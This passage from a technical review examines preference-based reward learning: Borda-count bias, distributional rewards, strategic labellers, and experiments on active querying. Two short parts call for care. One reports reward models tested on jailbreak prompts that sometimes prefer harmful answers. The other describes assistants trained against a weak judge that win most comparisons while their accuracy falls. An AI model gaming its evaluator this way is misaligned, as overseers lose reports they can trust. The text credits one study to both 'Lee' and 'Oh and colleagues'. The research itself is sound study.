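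Bradley–Terry training on data with hidden context provably ranks items by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An item's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another item, averaged over all the other items. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can represent any reward function. When hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every item, this ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. But no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

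The Borda count can also depend on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | B 60%, C 60% | 60% |
| B | A 40%, C 100% | 70% |
| C | A 40%, B 0% | 20% |

The learned reward ranks B first, even though most people prefer A to B. Without C in the pool, it would have ranked A first.

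The ranking therefore depends on how often the learner asks about each pair. Everyone prefers B to C, so a disagreement-based learner soon stops asking about that pair. If it asks about B and C less than a third as often as each of the other pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit puts A first instead. The acquisition rule has then changed whose preferences decide the result, even though every label was accurate.

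Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls to 40% and A wins.

Asking people to score answers instead of comparing them would recover the average benefit if everyone used the same scale and answered honestly. But people can exaggerate their scores, and in the legal study, scores were less reliable than comparisons.

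### Why an ensemble treats a split population as settled

Suppose half of people strongly prefer a friendly answer and half strongly prefer a terse one. After ten labels on this pair, the predictions of ensemble members trained on separate resamples of the labels might typically differ from the observed share by about 16 percentage points. After 1,000 labels, the difference would be about 1.6 points, so all the members would predict close to 50%. The information gain estimated from their predictions is then almost zero, so the learner queries other pairs.

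The ensemble's members would make the same prediction for the two equally good boiler answers, where nobody has reason to care which is chosen. Their agreement correctly indicates that another anonymous label would barely change the average prediction, but a developer can't tell from it whether people are indifferent or deeply divided.

In practice, a reward model may not predict an even split when annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined labels to predict helpfulness scores. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a preference and 0.86 when most called a tie. When annotators clearly preferred different answers, the average gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie. Training on every individual label instead didn't solve the problem.

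### Predicting a range of rewards

One response is to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model gives each answer a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ that represents hidden context. Then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, σ doesn't have to shrink as labels accumulate.

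The researchers tested this on Bai and colleagues' data, in which people had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They didn't tell the model which standard applied to each pair. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in the model's rewards for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone, but 53% for the combined data. The lower share for the combined data revealed the conflict between the two standards.

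They also tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from an assistant. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. A distributional model did so 32.1% of the time when it scored each answer by its average reward, but 13.4% of the time when it used the bottom 1% of the answer's reward distribution. Scoring by the bottom 1% caused little loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

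Scoring by the worst case worked well here because the low rewards came from people looking for harm. If a small group strongly objected to correct medical advice, the same rule would let them block it. The range is also partly an assumption, because many distributions that imply different strengths of feeling fit a 60% preference for A.

Zhang and colleagues used labels that recorded whether a preference was slight or strong, and trained models to predict the full spread of answers. On MultiPref, the best model gave a divided pair a higher disagreement score than an agreed pair about 62% of the time. On HelpSteer2, the best model did so about 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and ordinary reward models did slightly worse than that. The improvement is too small for a developer to rely on the model alone to find divided questions.

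### Modelling labellers and choosing whom to ask

A developer who records who gave each label can split labeller i's reward into a shared part and a personal part:

rᵢ(A) = r(A) + dᵢ(A)

The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) recommends representing individual and group effects separately. It also distinguishes systematic differences, which a model can learn, from random ones. In the friendly-or-terse example, such a model could learn that each half of the population has a firm preference.

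Learning dᵢ takes many labels from each person. Wang and colleagues' dataset averages only about 20 to 30 labels per annotator, and the thousand annotators of *HelpSteer2* rarely judged the same samples. With so few labels and so little overlap, it is hard to tell whether somebody's choices look unusual because of the person or the samples. These models can pool information between similar people, but they don't correct a mistake that everybody makes, because that mistake becomes part of r(A).

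The learner could also choose whom to ask, because a more reliable labeller provides more information per label. For the drug dose, a pharmacist's label might be worth the extra cost. But someone has to find out which labellers are reliable. If 60% of people pick the wrong dose, a method that judges labellers by their agreement with the majority would rate the pharmacist as least reliable. To avoid this, the developer needs some questions with independently checked answers.

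Questions of taste or values have no such answers. For the college-admissions assistant, asking more low-income students would produce a different reward, and no acquisition rule can determine how much weight each group should get.

### A labeller who gains by slowing the learner

Labellers may also have an interest in how long the learning takes. In *The Human-AI Substitution Game*, Yan and Zhang (2024) study a labeller who is paid per label and will be replaced by the trained system. The labeller can decline questions, at no cost to the learner, but can't lie, and is paid only if the right candidate can eventually be identified.

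Suppose there are 1,024 candidates. The pool has ten questions whose answers give the right candidate's number in binary, and 1,024 others that each ask whether one particular candidate is right. A cooperative labeller would answer the ten binary questions, but a strategic one would decline them and answer only the others, so the learner may need 1,023 labels instead of ten. Yan and Zhang prove that in some cases like this, strategic refusals raise the number of labels needed from logarithmic to linear in the size of the pool, whatever the learner does.

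In other cases, a refusal rules out candidates. Suppose two candidates differ on only one question and the labeller declines to answer it. No other question can tell them apart, so if the labeller has to leave the right candidate identifiable, neither of these two can be right. Yan and Zhang call the remaining candidates the effective version space. Their algorithm always asks the question that splits this set most evenly. In the worst case, it needs at most about ln|H| times as many labels as the best possible method, where |H| is the number of candidates.

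These theoretical results assume a labeller who knows the right candidate, and they don't show that real labellers behave this way. Drawing conclusions from a skipped question is also unsafe when people skip because they are unsure, which is most likely when two options are nearly equal. Treating such a skip as strategic could eliminate the right candidate.

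## How many labels disagreement-based querying saves in experiments

The proofs that disagreement-based querying saves labels mostly assume conditions that real labellers and reward models don't meet, so only experiments can show how many labels it saves in practice.

A fair test gives every method, including random sampling, the same number of labels from the same pool of pairs and trains the same kind of reward model on them. Each method should be run with several random seeds, because with a few dozen labels a lucky draw can affect the result more than the method does. The labels should come from people, because a program that applies a known reward doesn't make the mistakes people share. The test should also include the cost of choosing which pairs to label, because a developer could spend that money on labels for more randomly chosen pairs.

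Suppose that with random sampling a reward model reaches 70% accuracy after 1,000 labels and 71% after 2,000. A querying rule that reaches 71% with 1,000 labels improves accuracy by only one point at that number of labels, but it halves the number needed to reach 71%. Most experiments measure the gain in accuracy, or in the behaviour of the trained system, so readers have to work out the saving in labels themselves.

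### Robot control

Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained agents for simulated robots and Atari games by asking people to compare short clips, choosing the clips on which an ensemble's predictions varied most. Gleave and Irving (2022) report in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that this improved sample efficiency in about three quarters of the tasks, though results varied a great deal between tasks. A developer with a single task can't easily find out whether the method helps, because comparing it with random sampling would use up the labels it was supposed to save.

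Shin and colleagues first checked whether the usual benchmarks can be used to distinguish good rewards from bad ones. They used D4RL, a public collection of recorded movements from which a simulated robot learns without any new trials. When they replaced every reward in a dataset with the same constant, the robot often did just as well. On one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, it scored 1,193 with the constant and 1,152 with the true reward. Learning from recordings keeps a robot close to the recorded behaviour, so good recordings produce good behaviour whatever the reward. Tasks where this happens are therefore almost useless for comparing query rules.

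They therefore focused on five tasks where a constant reward clearly hurt performance. A program labelled the pairs without errors. In the two mazes, it labelled five random pairs and then one chosen pair per round. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it labelled 50 random pairs and then ten chosen pairs per round. In the table, a score of 100 means the robot did as well as one trained on the true reward, and 0 means it did no better than random behaviour. The last two columns give the reward model's accuracy on new pairs after ten rounds.

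| Task | Score, random pairs | Score, ensemble disagreement | Accuracy, random pairs | Accuracy, ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 86.7% | 91.6% |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 68.6% | 78.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 96.1 | 113.7 | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 84.1% | 88.1% |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 97.8% | 98.6% |

Shin and colleagues conclude that disagreement-based querying beat random sampling on all five tasks, but in their results random sampling did better on merging traffic. The scores are averages of only three runs. The reward model became more accurate on every task, including merging traffic, so a more accurate reward did not always produce better behaviour.

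The accuracy figures also give a rough idea of how many labels were saved. On the kitchen task, five rounds of questions chosen by disagreement gave slightly higher accuracy than ten rounds of random questions. On the other four tasks, five chosen rounds gave lower accuracy than ten random rounds, so disagreement saved less than half of the questions asked after the start.

Which way of choosing questions worked better depended on the algorithm the robot used to learn from the reward. With a second algorithm, choosing questions at random led to better scores than choosing them by ensemble disagreement, both in the small maze (87.0 against 54.8) and in the medium one (41.1 against 33.1). Shin and colleagues suspect that the choice of questions and the learning algorithm interact in complex ways.

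They then repeated the medium maze with people. Six participants each labelled 100 random pairs, and each method got 15 labels from one person's set. On the maze's own scale, where training on the true reward gave 134.6, random questions averaged 119.8 and ensemble disagreement 117.3. When the researchers pooled all 600 labels and let each method pick 15, random questions averaged 122.5 and disagreement 122.6. They attribute the lack of a gain to the small pools, which offer fewer unusually informative pairs than the full dataset. That is plausible, but the experiment changed both the pool and the labellers, so we can't separate their effects.

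In a larger experiment, Zhou and Biyik compared queries chosen by information gain with random ones. They used 12 datasets, with 12 seeds for each and a pool of 150,000 pairs. Each learner started with eight labels and then made 60 queries. A program supplied the answers with Bradley–Terry errors, so roughly 5 to 15% were wrong. The score was the probability the reward model assigned to the answers on 3,000 test pairs, averaged over the whole run. The table covers Zhou and Biyik's own method, PreferenceEKF, which tracks uncertainty along a few directions in parameter space, and four alternatives.

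| How the learner represents uncertainty | Gain from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a Gaussian around the trained network) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions raised the ensemble's score by 0.12, but its score with random questions was low. The reported differences imply that PreferenceEKF with random questions scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen ones. Switching from the ensemble to PreferenceEKF, while still asking random questions, would therefore have raised the score by about 0.16. In this experiment, the method of learning from each label mattered at least as much as the choice of which labels to request.

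When Zhou and Biyik trained robots on the learned rewards, all the methods that chose which questions to ask led to similar performance. Their datasets also come from D4RL, so the reward may hardly matter in some of these tasks. None of the methods predicted labels from a crowd of human annotators well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to the annotators' differing preferences, since they designed PreferenceEKF for one person at a time.

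### Language models

Gleave and Irving tested disagreement-based querying on a language model, using real human labels from an earlier project in which people compared machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. They turned a 417-million-parameter language model into an ensemble of reward models and used each of three rules to select 4,096 of about 93,000 comparisons, picking one from 16 random candidates at each step. The rules were the variance of the ensemble's predicted probabilities, Thompson sampling, and uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair with a prediction closest to 50%. Over five seeds, none of the rules produced reward models that were significantly more accurate on new comparisons than those trained with random sampling.

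To look for the cause, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it as a simulated labeller, so they knew the exact probability of each answer. Then they measured whether the ensemble disagreed most where its predictions were furthest off. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the errors perfectly. The correlation rose modestly with more ensemble members and larger models. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model, and they propose pretraining several models separately. Eisenstein and colleagues later did this with reward models and found that different pretraining seeds removed some shared errors but not all.

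Four years later, Melikidze and colleagues tested a wider range of rules in ActiveUltraFeedback, a system for building preference datasets. Thirty open-weight language models answered each prompt. The system used every prompt, so the rule chose only which two answers to compare. An ensemble of small networks on a frozen backbone estimated the rewards. A large language model, instead of people, scored the chosen answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the answer with the higher average was treated as the preferred one.

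The researchers then trained a new 8-billion-parameter reward model on each finished dataset and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They also trained an assistant on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. The table gives the gains over the untrained starting model.

| How the rule picks two answers | Answers judged per prompt | Gain in RewardBench 2 score | Gain in assistant's average score |
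|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| The most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two likely best answers (double Thompson sampling) | 2 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| The largest optimistic gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| The judge's best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.318 | 0.111 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2, and below 0.008 in the assistant's score, as insignificant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs worked no better than choosing random ones for the reward model and clearly worse for the assistant. Their own selection rule, DeltaUCB, beat random choice on both.

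To see how InfoMax and DeltaUCB differ, suppose the ensemble puts the reward gap between two answers at 0 for pair A and 4 for pair B, each give or take 1. The chance that the first answer wins is then between 27% and 73% for pair A and between 95% and 99% for pair B. InfoMax picks pair A, the likely tie, because its range is wider. DeltaUCB picks pair B because its upper limit is higher, even though the winner is almost certain.

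The successful rule therefore selects mainly pairs with an obvious winner, which is nearly the opposite of selecting pairs on which candidates disagree. Pairing the judge's best and worst answers uses no uncertainty estimate, yet it produced about two thirds of DeltaUCB's advantage over random pairs on RewardBench 2. However, it requires judging all 30 answers, and the ensemble may have helped mainly by finding large gaps without judging them all.

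This looks odd in terms of information gain, which is close to zero for a pair whose winner the ensemble already predicts confidently. But the researchers trained the final reward model separately from the ensemble, so a pair that adds no information for the ensemble might still be quite informative for a new model. Its label is also less likely to be wrong.

Melikidze and colleagues report equal or better results with as little as one sixth of the data. This holds for the assistants, which did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for their large gaps than with 60,000 random ones. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs, roughly a third fewer, to match the full dataset without active selection. The experiment didn't save any computing, because the researchers generated and scored all the answers in advance to compare many selection rules.

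Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no reliable benefit from choosing which comparisons to label when an assistant learns from comparisons of its own latest answers. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labels came from reward models and three versions of GPT-5. They tested a single selection rule, which picks the prompts where the assistant's answers have the highest entropy (its choice of words is least predictable), then the pairs of answers with the largest reward margin according to the assistant itself. The rule didn't use an ensemble, so the experiments didn't test disagreement-based querying.

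With a strong reward model as judge, the 1.7-billion-parameter assistant beat its starting version 50 to 60% of the time, and the selection rule made no meaningful difference. With GPT-5-mini as judge, active selection did worse than random selection on the same budget. With a weak judge, assistants could win over 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten points, so those runs would have looked successful if only win rates had been reported.

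Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it trained on harmlessness with random pairs, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With actively selected pairs, its accuracy barely changed. The drop with random pairs varied widely because the model collapsed with some seeds and not with others. The differences were far smaller for the larger or newer models, and preventing collapse never led to a meaningful gain in win rate.

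The rule made each cycle of asking and training take about 20.2 times as long as with random selection. Whether that matters depends on the price of a label. Suppose a cycle collects 100 labels and uses $1 of computing with random selection, and therefore about $20 with active selection. With human labels at $1.30 each, a cycle costs $131 with random selection and about $150 with active selection, so active selection breaks even if it needs 13% fewer cycles. With language-model labels at $0.02 each, the costs are $3 and about $22, and active selection would need 86% fewer cycles to break even.

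The best evidence for ensemble disagreement in language models comes from *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026). To choose which prompts to send to the labeller, which in these experiments was a fixed reward model, the assistant writes 20 answers to each prompt and every member of the ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. If the votes are spread over many answers, the method requests a label from the labeller. If the votes agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself. A threshold that adapts to each batch separates the two cases. The assistant trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the labeller's, so that it doesn't learn from its own labels.

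AERO used about half as many paid labels as ordinary online training, which compares two answers to every prompt. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, AERO used 31,500 labels and ordinary training used 64,000. AERO's final length-corrected win rate was 15.3%, compared with 12.9% for ordinary training, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a separate language model. In a single run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO used 18,300 labels rather than 38,400 and finished at 44.4%, compared with 40.5%. But AERO also chooses its pairs differently and trains on the ensemble's labels, so these figures don't isolate the effect of disagreement.

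One further experiment comes close to isolating the effect of choosing queries by disagreement. Singhal and colleagues kept everything else in AERO the same but sent prompts to the paid labeller at random, at AERO's average rate. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, routing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every label count the two methods shared, and did better over the whole run in all three pairs of runs. If the methods were equally good, disagreement would win all three pairs by luck one time in eight. The same reward model also supplied the labels and judged the win rate.

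In this design, random routing also leaves some high-disagreement prompts to the ensemble, whose labels are probably least reliable there. Part of AERO's advantage may therefore come from avoiding bad automatic labels, and a developer who trains only on human labels wouldn't get that benefit.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Task | Labels from | Rule | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
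| Shin and colleagues | Five control tasks | Program, no errors | Ensemble vote split | Random pairs | Better behaviour on four tasks, worse on one |
| Shin and colleagues | Medium maze | Six people | Ensemble vote split | Random pairs | Slightly worse, or level with pooled labels |
| Zhou and Biyik | 12 control datasets | Program, some errors | Information gain | Random pairs | Large gain for the ensemble, none significant for PreferenceEKF |
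| Gleave and Irving | Comparing summaries | People | Variance across an ensemble | Random pairs | No significant gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Reward model for chat | Language model | Most uncertain pair | Random pairs | Up 0.019, not significant |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Reward model for chat | Language model | Largest optimistic gap | Random pairs | Up 0.061, significant |
| Oh and colleagues | Training chat assistants | Reward models and GPT-5 | Entropy, then reward margin | Random pairs | No consistent gain |
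| Singhal and colleagues | Training a chat assistant | Reward model | Ensemble vote entropy | Random choice of prompts, same rate | Better in all three runs |

Disagreement and information gain showed their clearest gains with simulated labels, while the experiments with people by Shin and colleagues and by Gleave and Irving found none. The source of the labels can't fully explain this difference, because Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain with automatic labels, and Zhao and Jun's rule for noisy preferences beat random sampling on real human comparisons. Testing the effect of label source properly would require running the same rule on the same pool with both human and simulated labels.

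Poor uncertainty estimates would explain more of the evidence. Dropout often represents the plausible candidates badly, and using it to choose questions gained nothing in Zhou and Biyik's test. In the medium maze, Shin and colleagues scored 52.6 with dropout disagreement, well below the 71.6 from random questions. In Gleave and Irving's experiment, the best correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36, which is weak but not useless. If both were normally distributed, the comparison with the most disagreement out of 16 would have an expected error about two thirds of a standard deviation above the mean. With perfect estimates, it would be 1.8 standard deviations above. Weak estimates would therefore shrink the gain, without necessarily removing it, to a size that an experiment with five seeds might not detect.

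Accurate probability estimates don't guarantee that choosing questions will save labels. In a calibration test on one task, PreferenceEKF's predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies better than any other method's, yet it gained little from choosing questions because it already learned so much from random ones. Shin and colleagues saw a related pattern with HalfCheetah, where disagreement had its largest lead when the ensemble started with 50 labels. They think that 25 labels were too few to train a useful ensemble, and that with 100 the reward model was already good.

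Some query rules do worse than random sampling because they select near ties, where labels are noisy. Double Thompson sampling looks for the best answers, so it often compares two strong ones, and Melikidze and colleagues found that this trained the reward model less well than random pairs did. InfoMax favours likely ties for the reason shown above. Gleave and Irving similarly suspect that uncertainty sampling selected summaries that people can't reliably tell apart.

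But near ties don't explain Gleave and Irving's result with the variance rule, which already gives such pairs low scores and still didn't beat random sampling. AERO also filters out near ties by dropping pairs whose average uncertainty is about that of a prediction between 29% and 71%. Removing this filter made only a small difference. The labeller in that experiment never made random errors, so the filter might matter more with human labellers.

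Oh and colleagues instead favour the explanation that a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs, so any reasonable set of labels will steer it. The stabilising effect on Gemma-2B and its near absence in the stronger models fit this explanation. So do the control experiments, because those networks started from random weights and had no such knowledge. But AERO used a modern pretrained model and still gained from disagreement-based querying. Oh and colleagues also didn't vary the amount of pretraining on its own, since their models come from different families and differ in many other ways. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, and they leave open what would happen at 70 billion or more.

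Strong pretraining may also make the ensemble's members disagree less. Gleave and Irving point out that fine-tuning saves labels by keeping each reward model close to the pretrained one, which also keeps the members close to each other.

The last explanation is that useful pairs may be common in the pool. If half of all pairs would teach the reward model something useful, a perfect rule needs half as many labels as random sampling, and an imperfect one saves less. Oh and colleagues think that answers from the current assistant form a pool of this kind. The saving could be much larger when useful pairs are rare. In the opening case, one pair in fifty forced a choice between accuracy and length. If a rule chooses from 16 random pairs at a time, as in Gleave and Irving's experiment, at least one such pair would be among them 28% of the time, so the rule could select one 14 times as often as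 random sampling does.

That kind of saving would hardly show up in most of these tests, because such pairs are just as rare among test pairs drawn from the same pool. Getting all of them right would raise a reward model's test score by at most two points, which variation between seeds could hide. The benefit might appear only when an assistant trains against the reward, but Gleave and Irving measured only accuracy on held-out comparisons. Melikidze and colleagues did train assistants, but directly on the chosen pairs rather than against a learned reward, so their experiment didn't test this either.
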